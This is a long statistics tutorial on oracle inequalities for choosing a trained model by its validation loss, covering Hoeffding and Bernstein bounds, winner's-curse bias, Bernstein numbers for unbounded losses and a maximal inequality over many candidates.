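# Oracle inequalities for choosing a model by validation loss

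## Selecting a trained model by its loss on held-out data

Hold-out selection is a standard way to choose among trained predictive models. An analyst splits a dataset in two, trains several models on the first part, measures the average loss of each on the second, and keeps the model with the lowest average. The analyst cannot observe a model's true expected loss on new data, so the chosen model may not be the one with the lowest expected loss. Oracle inequalities put an upper bound on how much higher its expected loss can be than the best model's. They are named after an imaginary adviser, the oracle, who knows the distribution that generated the data and so always picks the best model.

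Suppose a team has trained 100 classifiers on one part of a dataset. They differ in architecture or regularisation strength, and some differ only in random seed. The team runs them all on the remaining 10,000 labelled examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors, say 790. How much worse might that classifier be than the best of the 100?

### Loss, risk and the split

A *loss* is a number that scores one prediction against one outcome. For the classifiers, it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In regression, it is usually the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The *risk* of a model, written R, is its expected loss on a fresh example from the true distribution. For the classifiers, this is the probability of a wrong label.

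Some risk is unavoidable when identical inputs can have different labels. In a two-label problem, the Bayes classifier has the lowest possible risk. It outputs label 1 wherever that label has a probability of at least one half given the input. *Excess risk* is a model's risk minus the smallest risk any predictor could have. Arlot and Celisse (2009) show in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that excess risk under squared loss is the mean squared distance between the model and the true regression function, and that under the negative log-likelihood it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

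Let n0 be the number of training examples and n1 the number of validation examples, here 10,000. The theory assumes that all of these examples are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the split is independent of the observations, as *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation* (van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan, 2006) states explicitly. A random shuffle or a rule fixed beforehand meets this condition, but moving awkward-looking examples into the training part violates it.

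The *candidates* are the K models trained on the first part, and their training must finish before anyone looks at the validation part. The *validation loss* of candidate k, written R̂(k), is its average loss on the n1 validation examples. A *selector* is a rule that returns exactly one candidate, here the one with the lowest validation loss. A rule that averages the predictions of the ten best classifiers is not a selector, though such an average could itself be a candidate.

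### Empirical risk minimisation over 100 fixed functions

*Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing whatever has the lowest average loss on a sample. Ordinary training often does this over a vast set, such as all possible weights of a network. The difficulty is overfitting. Training uses the same examples to fit the model and to score it, so the average training loss tends to be lower than the risk. Van der Vaart and colleagues interpret the penalties in classical selection criteria, such as those of Akaike and Mallows, as partly a correction for this double use of the data. Penalised selection uses every example for training, but it requires working out a suitable penalty for each new situation.

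Hold-out selection is also empirical risk minimisation, but over K functions and on examples that were not used to produce them. Given the training data, each candidate is a fixed function, so its losses on the n1 validation examples are independent draws of a random variable whose mean is the candidate's risk, R(k). Their average, R̂(k), is therefore an unbiased estimate of R(k). Recent papers cover this step in a sentence. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) uses it to choose between two predictors, and *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses it for classifiers that must withstand deliberately altered inputs.

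In the running example, the number of validation errors varies like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. A classifier with a risk of 8% makes 800 errors in 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 27, so its validation loss is usually within about half a percentage point of its risk.

The argument does not depend on how the candidates were produced. Dudoit and van der Laan (2003), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment*, treat learning procedures as black boxes that turn data into predictors. The same set of candidates can include a decision tree, a neural network and a model whose training failed.

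Validation loss is an unbiased estimate of risk for each candidate taken separately, but not for the winner, because the validation examples determine which candidate wins. In the extreme case where all 100 classifiers have a risk of exactly 8% and err independently, the lowest validation loss would be around 7.3%. Reporting this figure as the winner's error rate would understate it by about 0.7 points. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same hard examples, which makes the bias smaller. In the extreme case, the choice itself would do no harm, since all the classifiers are equally good. Estimating the winner's risk is therefore a separate problem from picking a good winner, and oracle inequalities address the second.

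### The form of an oracle inequality

The *oracle* is the candidate with the lowest true risk, and R* denotes that risk. Since R* depends on the unknown distribution, no one can identify the oracle from data with certainty. The *shortfall* is the risk of the selected candidate minus R*. An *oracle inequality* is a bound of the form

R(k̂) ≤ (1 + 2δ) · R* + remainder,

where k̂ is the selected candidate and δ is zero or a positive number. The multiplier 1 + 2δ is the *leading factor*, and the inequality is *sharp* when the factor equals 1. The *remainder* grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with n1. Some versions bound the expected risk, averaged over possible draws of the data. Others bound the risk actually incurred and hold with probability at least 1 − η, where η is the *failure probability*.

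Some oracle inequalities bound the risk and others bound the excess risk, and the difference matters whenever the leading factor exceeds 1. Suppose the oracle errs on 8% of fresh examples and the Bayes classifier on 5%, so the oracle's excess risk is 3 points. Ignoring the remainder term, a leading factor of 1.2 allows an error rate of 9.6% when applied to the risk. Applied to the excess risk, it allows 3.6 points above the Bayes classifier, or an error rate of 8.6%. Getting the tighter bound requires no change to the selection procedure, because subtracting the best possible predictor's loss from every candidate's loss on each validation example doesn't change the candidates' ranking. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that one can therefore run the selector without knowing the best possible predictor.

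An oracle inequality compares the selected model only with the available candidates. If the selected classifier in the example just given has a risk of 8.2%, its excess risk of 3.2 points is the oracle's excess risk of 3 points plus a shortfall of 0.2 points relative to the oracle. The inequality bounds only the shortfall. If the team had trained all 100 classifiers on scrambled labels, so that the best of them erred on 40% of examples, the inequality would still hold, and the selected classifier would have an error rate of 40% or a little more. The inequality does not require a correct model among the candidates, and Arlot and Celisse note that the target may lie outside every model under consideration.

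A selector can come close to the oracle's risk without choosing the oracle. If two classifiers have risks of 8.00% and 8.01%, comparing them on 10,000 examples is often little better than a coin toss, but the wrong choice raises the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. Arlot and Celisse distinguish estimation, where only the quality of the final predictor counts, from identification, where the analyst wants to know which model is true. They also report a 2005 proof by Yang that these goals can conflict. In regression, no selection procedure can both recover the true model with a probability that tends to one and attain the best possible worst-case rate of estimation.

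### Best on this dataset, or best on average

The word "oracle" has two meanings in this literature. Van der Vaart and colleagues use it for the candidate with the lowest true risk among those trained on the dataset at hand, with the risk averaged over the splits if there are several. This oracle depends on both the distribution and the examples that fell into the training part. *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting* (Hasson, Maddix and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the learning procedure with the lowest average risk over all the training sets it might have received.

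Choosing the procedure with the lowest average risk can give a higher error rate than choosing the best trained classifier for each dataset. Suppose that on half of all datasets procedure A yields a classifier with a 7% error rate, and on the other half one with 11%, while procedure B yields 8.5% every time. A averages 9%, so B is the better procedure. But someone who could see the true risks after training would choose A's classifier when its error rate was 7% and B's otherwise, for an average of 7.75%.

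The general fact behind this is that the average of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the averages:

E[min over k of R(k)] ≤ min over k of E[R(k)].

A bound on expected risk relative to the best candidate from the actual dataset is therefore also a bound relative to the best procedure on average, with the same leading factor and remainder. Van der Vaart and colleagues take this step when they apply their theorem to regression and classification. The reverse does not hold, because a selector that always returned B would match the best procedure on average but do 1.5 points worse than the best candidate every time A had trained well. R* refers to the stricter benchmark, the best candidate from the actual dataset.

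The relevant benchmark depends on the user's goal. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, make the corresponding distinction for error estimates. A practitioner about to deploy a model cares about that model's error, while a researcher comparing algorithms may care about the average error over datasets. They show that cross-validation, which uses each part of a dataset in turn for validation and then fits a final model to all the data, estimates the average error better than the final model's error. For least-squares linear regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance, they prove that the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error given the input features, so it carries no information about whether that particular fit came out well or badly.

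The team with 100 classifiers does not have that problem as long as it keeps the same model it scored, because each validation loss is then an unbiased estimate of that model's risk. However, the candidates learned from only n0 of the n0 + n1 examples, so Dudoit and van der Laan distinguish the oracle among models trained on the smaller sample from the oracle among models trained on all the examples.

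### Where the results come from

The papers usually cited for cross-validation go back to the mid-1970s, and the theory that followed dealt mostly with linear models and asymptotic results. According to van der Vaart and colleagues, oracle inequalities for cross-validation first appeared in three works of the early 2000s.

The book *Combinatorial Methods in Density Estimation* (Devroye and Lugosi, 2001) covers data splitting and selection from a finite number of probability densities. Its setting differs somewhat from the running example because the error is the area between two density curves, which is not an average of losses over examples.

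In *Splitting the Sample*, a chapter of their book, Györfi, Kohler and colleagues (2002) proved the regression result that later authors built on. They consider a single split, squared loss, and outcomes and predictions that stay within a known range. They call the oracle the "best random choice" of a parameter, random because it changes with the sample. They bound the expected excess risk of the selected model by 1 + δ times that of the best random choice, plus a remainder, and the bound holds at every sample size.

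Dudoit and van der Laan extended this to repeated splits and to bounded losses in general, in a 2003 working paper that became a journal article in 2005. They also reworked a step in the proof. Each candidate is a fixed function given the training data, but which one is selected is still random because it depends on the validation examples. A probability bound for one fixed candidate therefore does not automatically apply to the selected one. They instead bound the probability that any of the K candidates has a validation loss too far from its expected loss, which covers whichever candidate is selected.

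The 2006 paper by van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan removed the requirement that losses have an upper limit. It replaced a loss's maximum and variance with *Bernstein numbers*, a pair (M, v) that measures the loss's scale and spread. This allowed the paper to cover regression with Gaussian noise, where an error can be arbitrarily large. The paper also covered classification under a margin condition, which assumes that the variance of the excess loss is small when the excess risk is small.

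In *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, van de Geer (2006) compared cross-validation with the method Vladimir Koltchinskii had developed in that lecture. His method selects models using bounds based on Rademacher complexities, which measure how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Van de Geer asked whether cross-validation might be more user-friendly, and showed that it can lead to oracle behaviour when the margin behaviour of each model is known.

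Twenty years later, authors tend to prove the version they need in an appendix. *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) includes a typical version for squared loss and a finite family of fixed functions with values between 0 and 1. It bounds the selected function's expected squared distance from the truth by twice that of the best function in the family, plus a remainder.

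## The basic guarantee when losses are bounded

The simplest oracle inequality assumes a fixed list of K candidates and a loss that lies between 0 and some number B. For classification errors, B is 1. The proof combines a deterministic argument about minima with a bound on how much validation losses differ from risks.

### Comparing the winner with the oracle

Write k* for the oracle. The selector chose k̂ because no candidate had a lower validation loss, so

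R̂(k̂) ≤ R̂(k*).

Now suppose that every candidate's validation loss lies within t of its risk. Then the winner's risk is at most R̂(k̂) + t, and the oracle's validation loss is at most R* + t. Putting these together gives

R(k̂) ≤ R̂(k̂) + t ≤ R̂(k*) + t ≤ R* + 2t.

The shortfall is therefore at most twice the largest gap between validation loss and risk among the candidates. The factor of two covers the case where validation loss understates the winner's risk and overstates the oracle's. If t is 1 percentage point, an oracle with a risk of 8% and a classifier with a risk of 10% might both have a validation loss of 9%. If the tie is broken in favor of the worse classifier, the shortfall is 2 points.

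### How far validation losses stray

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can be from its mean. For one candidate's losses on the n1 validation examples, it gives

P(|R̂(k) − R(k)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2 n1 t² / B²).

To prove the bound, let D be the sum of the n1 losses minus its expected value, and let s be any positive number. D reaches n1·t exactly when exp(sD) reaches exp(s·n1·t). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of exp(sD) divided by exp(s·n1·t). Because the losses are independent, that expected value is a product of n1 factors, one per example. Each factor is at most exp(s²B²/8), because each loss lies in an interval of length B. Choosing s = 4t/B² minimizes the resulting bound, giving exp(−2 n1 t²/B²). The same argument bounds the probability of deviations below the mean, and adding the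 two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

For one classifier and 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 27% for a gap of 1 point or more, and at most 0.07% for a gap of 2 points or more. These bounds are loose for a classifier with a risk of 8%. Its validation loss has a standard deviation of 0.27 points and differs from its risk by a full point or more only about 0.02% of the time. The inequality uses only the range of the losses, so it must also hold for a classifier with a risk of 50%, whose validation loss varies nearly twice as much.

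The comparison argument needs all K gaps to be small at once. The *union bound* deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds whether or not the events are independent, which matters here because all the candidates face the same validation examples. The probability that any validation loss strays by t or more is therefore at most 2K exp(−2 n1 t²/B²). Setting this equal to the failure probability η and solving for t gives

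t = B √(log(2K/η) / (2 n1)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Doubling t gives the oracle inequality. With probability at least 1 − η,

R(k̂) ≤ R* + B √(2 log(2K/η) / n1).

The leading factor is 1, so the inequality is sharp. It holds for every data distribution and every list of candidates, as long as the list was complete before anyone looked at the validation part.

For the team with 100 classifiers and 10,000 validation examples, η = 0.05 gives t = 0.020 and a shortfall of at most 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points. The winner made 790 errors, a validation loss of 7.9%. The same calculation therefore places the winner's risk below 9.9% (its validation loss plus t) and every candidate's risk above 5.9% (the winner's validation loss minus t). A calculation of this kind gets both bounds right with probability at least 95%.

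The next table shows the bound on the shortfall for other sizes, again with B = 1 and η = 0.05.

| Candidates K | n1 = 1,000 | n1 = 10,000 | n1 = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.187 | 0.059 | 0.019 |

Recent papers still use this argument almost unchanged. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks whose layers can share sub-networks called experts. Part of its analysis pools separately fitted estimates, using independent validation data to choose the pooling strength from a finite grid. For losses between 0 and 1, the remainder is the one above with B = 1, except that the validation examples can have unequal weights. An effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, then replaces n1. For instance,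 if half of 10,000 examples count double, the effective size is 9,000.

Yang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Data-Driven Smooth-to-Hard Spectral Regularization for General Linear Inverse Problems*, prove a version of the guarantee with the same √(log(2K/η)/n1) factor for reconstructing matrices from noisy measurements, and test the reconstruction on heart scans. They use squared loss with Gaussian noise, so a single loss can be arbitrarily large. However, the squared noise adds the same amount to every candidate's validation loss, so it cancels when the candidates are compared. The remainder is proportional to the noise level and to a cap on the candidates' prediction errors.

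### Why the number of candidates matters so little

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the bound only from 0.041 to 0.051, because Hoeffding's probability falls exponentially in t². Multiplying the number of candidates by 100 multiplies the total failure probability by 100, but a modest increase in t brings it back down. Each tenfold increase in K adds only 2.3 to the logarithm, and the square root reduces the effect further. The team could offset the jump to 10,000 candidates by raising its validation sample from 10,000 to about 15,600 examples.

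Halving the bound requires four times as many validation examples. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 point when choosing among 100 candidates requires about 166,000.

The logarithm in the bound depends on the exponential tail. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, bounds the probability of a gap of t or more by B²/(4 n1 t²). With the same union bound, the limit on the shortfall becomes B√(K/(n1 η)), which is 0.45 for the 100 classifiers, too large to be useful. Van der Vaart and colleagues note that, in general, inequalities based on moments replace the logarithm of the number of candidates with a power of that number.

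Although the bound shrinks with every added validation example, the expected shortfall can grow. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives an example with two candidates whose true mean scores are 0 and 0.5, where higher is better. Each observed score is the true mean plus noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. With one score per candidate, the selector picks the worse candidate a quarter of the time, so the expected shortfall is 0.125. With the average of two scores per candidate, it picks the worse one five times in sixteen, and the expected shortfall rises to 0.156.

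### The winner's validation loss is too low

Among equally good candidates, like the 100 classifiers that all had a risk of 8%, the winner's validation loss is biased downwards but the shortfall is zero. When the candidates differ in quality, the bias and the shortfall are related. Taking averages over validation samples in R̂(k̂) ≤ R̂(k*) gives

E[R̂(k̂)] ≤ R* ≤ E[R(k̂)].

In the first step, the oracle's validation loss is an unbiased estimate of its risk because the oracle does not depend on the validation sample. The second step holds because no candidate has a lower risk than the oracle. On average, the winner's validation loss is therefore no higher than the oracle's risk.

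If two classifiers have risks of 8.0% and 8.2% and err independently on 10,000 validation examples, selecting the one with the lower validation loss gives the worse classifier about 30% of the time. The selected classifier's risk therefore averages 8.06%, while its validation loss averages 7.93%. The validation loss underestimates the risk by about 0.13 points on average, but the expected shortfall, measured against the better classifier's 8.0% risk, is only 0.06 points.

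The expected shortfall is at most the bias. For losses between 0 and B, the standard bound on the expected maximum of K such deviations limits both to B√(log K/(2 n1)), which is 0.015 for the 100 classifiers. This is much smaller than the earlier 0.041 because it limits an average over validation samples, while the earlier bound has to hold in 95% of them.

Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured the bias for fine-tuned language models. In each trial they chose the most accurate of three checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on 256 validation items, then scored it on a separate test sample. Its validation accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by an average of 1.69 points over 48 trials of sorting banking queries by intent, and 2.17 points over 64 trials of putting words into the right grammatical form. Three equally good checkpoints with independent errors would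 give biases of about 2.3 and 2.6 points at these accuracy levels, so the measured biases are plausible for checkpoints that differ somewhat in quality and share some of their errors. Based on these biases, the average shortfall was probably at most about 2 points, whereas the high-probability bound for three candidates and 256 examples is 19 points.

Chen and Li also found that the bias can be useful when a team later tests whether an update improves on the selected model. Reusing the old validation scores tends to make the existing model look better than it is, which lowers the risk of accepting a harmful update but can also block a useful one.

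### What an unbiased evaluation costs

Shah and Li study how far the bias can be corrected without collecting more data. They consider best-of-N selection, where a language model generates several answers and the system returns the one that a noisy judge scores highest. They assume m independent scores for each answer and seek an unbiased estimate of the selected answer's true mean score, averaged over the randomness of the selection.

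If the selection rule uses all m scores per answer, no formula based on those scores alone is unbiased for every distribution of scores. An unbiased estimate exists only for a rule that uses fewer than m. The Holdout method picks a winner using m − 1 scores per answer, evaluates it on the remaining score, and repeats this with each score held out in turn. The resulting estimate is unbiased only for the rule that uses m − 1 scores.

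This approach makes the estimate much noisier. With Gaussian scores of variance σ², the worst-case mean squared error of the best unbiased estimate shrinks only like σ²/√m, compared with σ²/m when some bias is allowed. For two equally good answers with 10,000 scores each, their formulas imply that any unbiased estimate has more than 23 times the mean squared error of reporting the winner's average score. Selecting on half the scores and evaluating on the rest avoids this penalty, but it evaluates a rule that selects using only half the scores.

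An easier solution is to use new data. Shah and Li show that one fresh score for the winner is enough for an unbiased evaluation of the rule that uses all m scores, though a single score is a noisy estimate. The team with 100 classifiers could similarly score the winner on labelled examples not used in training or selection. With 10,000 such examples, the standard deviation of the estimate would again be about 0.27 points. Shah and Li assume that different candidates' scores are independent, so their exact rates do not apply to the team's classifiers, which are all scored on the same examples.

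### Candidates that agree

The basic guarantee does not benefit from this overlap, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate separately. Suppose two classifiers each have a risk of 8%, and on 1% of examples exactly one of them is wrong. On 10,000 examples, each error count has a standard deviation of 27, but the counts mostly rise and fall together, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 10. It would be 38 if the classifiers erred independently. The selector's choice depends only on such differences, so it is far more reliable than the variation in the separate error counts suggests.

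Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the differences barely improves the bound, which falls from 0.041 to 0.039 for the 100 classifiers. The difference between a candidate's loss and the oracle's can lie anywhere from −B to B, an interval twice as long as before, and this nearly cancels the gain from having one deviation to control instead of two. Bellec (2017), in *Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators*, also works with differences from the oracle and uses an inequality that, unlike Hoeffding's, includes their variance, but then replaces the variance with its largest possible value. The remainder is again of order √(log K/n1), and Bellec proves that no selector can improve on this rate in general. Smaller bounds are possible when the variance of the differences is known to be small.

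The union bound is also loose, because it adds up the candidates' failure probabilities as if no two candidates ever failed together. If the team had saved the same classifier 100 times under different names, the shortfall would be zero, but the bound would still be 4.1 points. Classifiers that differ only in their random seed may come close to this. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that bounds that account for similarities between candidates need not grow with the number of candidates, but may be little better when the candidates are very different.

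## Bernstein numbers and losses without an upper limit

The basic guarantee is useless when the loss has no upper limit B. It therefore doesn't cover squared error in regression with Gaussian noise or the log loss of a probabilistic classifier. The log loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so it grows without limit as q approaches 0.

Clipping the predictions gives the loss a maximum again, as *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* (2026) points out for cross-entropy, another name for log loss. If no label gets a probability below one in a million, the log loss is at most 13.8. But the bound on the shortfall for 100 candidates and 10,000 validation examples is then 0.56, which is large compared with the log loss of 0.69 for a model that gives every correct label a probability of one half. Hoeffding's inequality uses the maximum loss however rarely it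 occurs, so a better bound has to take account of how often large losses happen.

### Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality, from 1924, uses the variance of the loss as well as its scale. Suppose a candidate's loss has variance σ² and never exceeds its mean by more than b. Then

P(R̂(k) − R(k) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n1 t² / (2(σ² + bt/3))).

The denominator has a variance term, σ², and a scale term, bt/3. For gaps t well below 3σ²/b, the variance term dominates and the probability falls off as it would for a Gaussian variable with the same variance. For larger gaps, the scale term dominates and the probability falls only exponentially in t.

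For a classifier with a risk of 8%, the variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. With 10,000 examples and b = 1, Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability of a gap of 1 percentage point or more in either direction by 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality gave a bound of 27%, and the true probability is about 0.02%.

*Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* (2026) contains a short proof of Bernstein's inequality that differs from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality in one step. Let W be the loss on one example minus its mean, and let s be positive. Hoeffding's proof bounds the expected value of exp(sW) using only the range of W, while Bernstein's expands the exponential as 1 + sW + (sW)²/2 + (sW)³/6 and so on. The linear term has mean zero. Because k! is at least 2 · 3^(k−2), the terms from the square onwards add up to at most (sW)²/(2(1 − sb/3)) when sb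 < 3. The expected value is therefore at most exp(s²σ²/(2(1 − sb/3))), and choosing s = t/(σ² + bt/3) gives the inequality.

The union bound now implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, every validation loss is within √(2σ²L/n1) + bL/(3n1) of its risk, where L = log(2K/η). If the team knew that each of its 100 classifiers had a risk of at most 10%, and therefore that σ² was at most 0.09, the bound on the shortfall would fall from 4.1 points to 2.5.

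The variance is usually unknown. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) also recommends Bernstein's inequality for losses with a small variance, and describes "empirical" versions that use the sample variance in place of the true one. For losses that are always 0 or 1, it uses the exact binomial distribution of the error count.

### Replacing the maximum with a pair of numbers

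Bernstein's proof needs the limit b only to control the terms after the square. A direct condition on those terms would do the same job, and it could hold for losses with no maximum. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan state such a condition in their 2006 paper. Let f be a candidate's loss on a fresh example. A pair (M, v) of positive numbers is a pair of *Bernstein numbers* for f if

M² E(exp(|f|/M) − 1 − |f|/M) ≤ v/2.

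Expanding the exponential turns this into a condition on moments:

E f²/2 + E|f|³/(6M) + E|f|⁴/(24M²) + … ≤ v/2.

The terms on the left are all nonnegative, so each is at most v/2. The first term gives E f² ≤ v, and the others give E|f|^k ≤ (k!/2) · v · M^(k−2) for every k > 2. Therefore v bounds the second moment, and M limits how fast the higher moments can grow.

With these limits in place of a maximum, the same proof gives

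P(R̂(k) − R(k) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n1 t² / (2(v + Mt))),

and the same bound for gaps in the other direction. Mitchell and van de Geer (2008), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for model selection*, start from moment limits of this kind and treat all the candidates together. In the notation used here, their result puts every validation loss within √(2vL/n1) + ML/n1 of its risk, with probability at least 1 − η.

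If a loss f has one pair of Bernstein numbers (M, v), it has many. A larger M shrinks the higher-order terms, which allows a smaller v, but v can't be less than E f². Adding a constant to a loss doesn't change how much its sample average differs from its mean, so, as van der Vaart and colleagues note, the Bernstein numbers of f + c can also be used for any constant c. Subtracting the mean is often a good choice.

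### Four rules for finding the numbers

Computing the expectation in the definition can be awkward. Van der Vaart and colleagues give four rules that often avoid it:

- If |f| never exceeds B, then (B, 1.5 E f²) is a pair for f.
- If |f| ≤ g, then any pair for g is also a pair for f.
- If f and g have pairs (M, v) and (M′, v′), then f + g has the pair with scale 2 max(M, M′) and spread 2(v + v′).
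- If f has the pair (M, v) and c is positive, then cf has the pair (cM, c²v).

We prove the first rule with M = B. For k ≥ 2, |f|^k is at most B^(k−2) f², so the left side of the definition is at most E f² times the sum of 1/k! over k ≥ 2. That sum is e − 2, or about 0.718, so the left side is below 0.75 E f², which is v/2 for v = 1.5 E f².

For classification error, the loss f is 0 or 1, so f² = f and E f² equals the risk. A classifier with a risk of 8% has the Bernstein numbers (1, 0.12).

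The third rule has a factor of 2 because the two quantities may rise and fall together. If f and g are identical, their sum is 2f. The second moment of 2f is four times that of f, and the rule gives 2(v + v) = 4v.

### Two losses made from one random number

Suppose the probability U that a model gives to the correct label is uniformly distributed on (0, 1) across fresh examples. The log loss is then −log U. It exceeds x exactly when U is below exp(−x), which happens with probability exp(−x), so the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1.

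For M > 1, the expected value of exp(f/M) is M/(M − 1), and the left side of the definition becomes

M² (M/(M − 1) − 1 − 1/M) = M/(M − 1).

Every M above 1 therefore works, with v = 2M/(M − 1). Setting M = 2 gives v = 4, and M = 11 gives v = 2.2. As M grows, v approaches the second moment, which is 2. For M ≤ 1 the expectation is infinite.

If M = 2 and v = 4 are Bernstein numbers for all 100 candidates, the shortfall with 10,000 validation examples is at most 0.17, without clipping. Subtracting the mean first lowers v to about 1.8 at M = 2 and reduces this limit to 0.11.

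Now take the loss U^(−1/3), which exceeds x with probability x^(−3) for x ≥ 1. An exponential grows faster than any power, so the expected value of exp(f/M) is infinite however large M is. This loss, like any loss with a power-law tail, therefore has no finite pair of Bernstein numbers. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75, so on a small sample it might still look less variable than the log loss.

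A loss has Bernstein numbers exactly when exp(|f|/M) has a finite mean for some M, so its tail must fall at least exponentially. Hasson and colleagues call this a weak moment condition, much weaker than a bounded range. It is still much stronger than finite variance, as the table shows.

| Loss | Probability of exceeding a large x | Bounded | Bernstein numbers | Finite variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
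| Classification error | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| −log U | exp(−x) | no | yes | yes |
| Square of Gaussian noise with variance 1 | roughly exp(−x/2) | no | yes | yes |
| Square of noise with tail exp(−x) | exp(−√x) | no | no | yes |
| U^(−1/3) | x^(−3) | no | no | yes |
| U^(−1/2) | x^(−2) | no | no | no |

A common intermediate assumption is that losses are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning their tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors* uses this assumption to extend a selection guarantee beyond bounded losses. −log U and the square of Gaussian noise are not sub-Gaussian, because their tails fall only exponentially.

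### Squared error

The fourth row of the table matters for regression because every squared error includes the square of the noise. Noise with an exponential tail has Bernstein numbers, but its square does not. Subtracting the true regression function's loss from every candidate's loss removes the squared noise without changing the candidates' ranking.

Write ε for the noise and h for the difference between a candidate's prediction and the true regression function. The excess loss is

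(ε − h)² − ε² = h² − 2εh.

The noise appears only in the second term, which is linear in it. Van der Vaart and colleagues assume that |h| never exceeds some number A, and that for some τ > 0 the conditional expected value of exp(τ|ε|) given the input is at most a constant ρ. The Bernstein numbers then follow in three steps.

The first step deals with the noise term. Since |h| ≤ A, the ratio |τεh|/A is at most τ|ε|. The function (exp(x) − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, so replacing the ratio with τ|ε| inside it can only raise the expectation. This gives

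A² E(exp(|τεh|/A) − 1 − |τεh|/A) ≤ E(exp(τ|ε|) h²) ≤ ρ E h².

So τεh has the pair (A, 2ρ E h²), and by the scaling rule 2εh has the pair (2A/τ, 8ρ E h²/τ²).

Next, h² is at most A², so the rule for bounded functions gives it the pair (A², 1.5 E h⁴). Since E h⁴ ≤ A² E h², the pair (A², 1.5 A² E h²) also works. Finally, the rule for sums combines the two parts into

M = 2 max(2A/τ, A²), v = (16ρ/τ² + 3A²) E h².

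The paper's version has slightly larger constants. E h² is the candidate's excess risk, so v shrinks in proportion to that risk as the candidate approaches the truth. The next section uses this to get a remainder of order 1/n1.

The rules are convenient but loose. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, A = 1 and τ = 1, they give M = 4 and v equal to about 47 times the excess risk. The second moment of the excess loss is at most 5 times the excess risk, or roughly a tenth of v.

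*From Isotonic to Lipschitz Regression* (2023) uses the same four rules to find a pair of Bernstein numbers for squared error in shape-restricted regression. *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression* (2026) and *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* instead verify the moment limits directly for sub-Gaussian noise, and subtract the oracle's loss rather than the true function's. Their remainders are proportional to the noise variance plus the square of a cap on the predictions.

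Using a different loss, such as absolute error, can remove the problem. Changing a prediction by h changes the absolute error by at most |h|, whatever the outcome. The excess loss is therefore at most A, and by the first two rules it has the pair (A, 1.5 E h²) for any noise distribution. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, has a similar property. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* suggests using the Huber loss to extend its squared-error results to heavy-tailed noise, a case the paper leaves open.

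### A maximal inequality for K candidates

The union bound gives a limit that holds with high probability. Van der Vaart and colleagues instead bound the expected risk of the selected model, by bounding the expected value of the largest deviation among the K candidates. They give each candidate an allowance proportional to its risk and count only the part of a deviation that exceeds the allowance.

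Let candidate k have Bernstein numbers (M_k, v_k) and a risk that is not negative. For any δ > 0 and any exponent p between 1 and 2,

E max over k of [R̂(k) − R(k) − δR(k)] ≤ (8 log(1 + K)/n1^(1/p)) · max over k of [M_k/n1^(1−1/p) + (v_k/(δR(k))^(2−p))^(1/p)].

The same limit holds when R(k) − R̂(k) replaces R̂(k) − R(k). The two ends of the range for p are the easiest to read. At p = 2, δ drops out of the right side, which becomes

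(8 log(1 + K)/√n1) · max over k of [M_k/√n1 + √v_k].

At p = 1 it is

(8 log(1 + K)/n1) · max over k of [M_k + v_k/(δR(k))],

which shrinks like 1/n1 as long as v_k is at most a constant times the risk.

The proof for p = 1 starts by applying Bernstein's inequality to a single candidate. The probability that its deviation exceeds the allowance δR(k) by x or more is at most exp(−n1 y²/(2(v_k + M_k y))), where y = x + δR(k). If the variance term v_k is larger than the scale term M_k y, this is at most exp(−n1 y²/(4v_k)), which is at most exp(−n1 δR(k) x/(4v_k)) because y² ≥ x · δR(k). The allowance therefore turns a Gaussian tail in x into an exponential one, with a rate proportional to n1 instead of √n1. If the scale term is larger, the probability is at most exp(−n1 y/(4M_k)), which is already exponential at a rate proportional to n1.

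The bound for a single candidate must still be extended to the maximum over K candidates. If K quantities each exceed x with probability at most exp(−Cx), their expected maximum is at most (2/C) log(1 + K). The proof applies the convex function exp(Cx/2) − 1 to the maximum and bounds the result by the sum over all K quantities. Adding the contributions of the variance case and the scale case gives the inequality.

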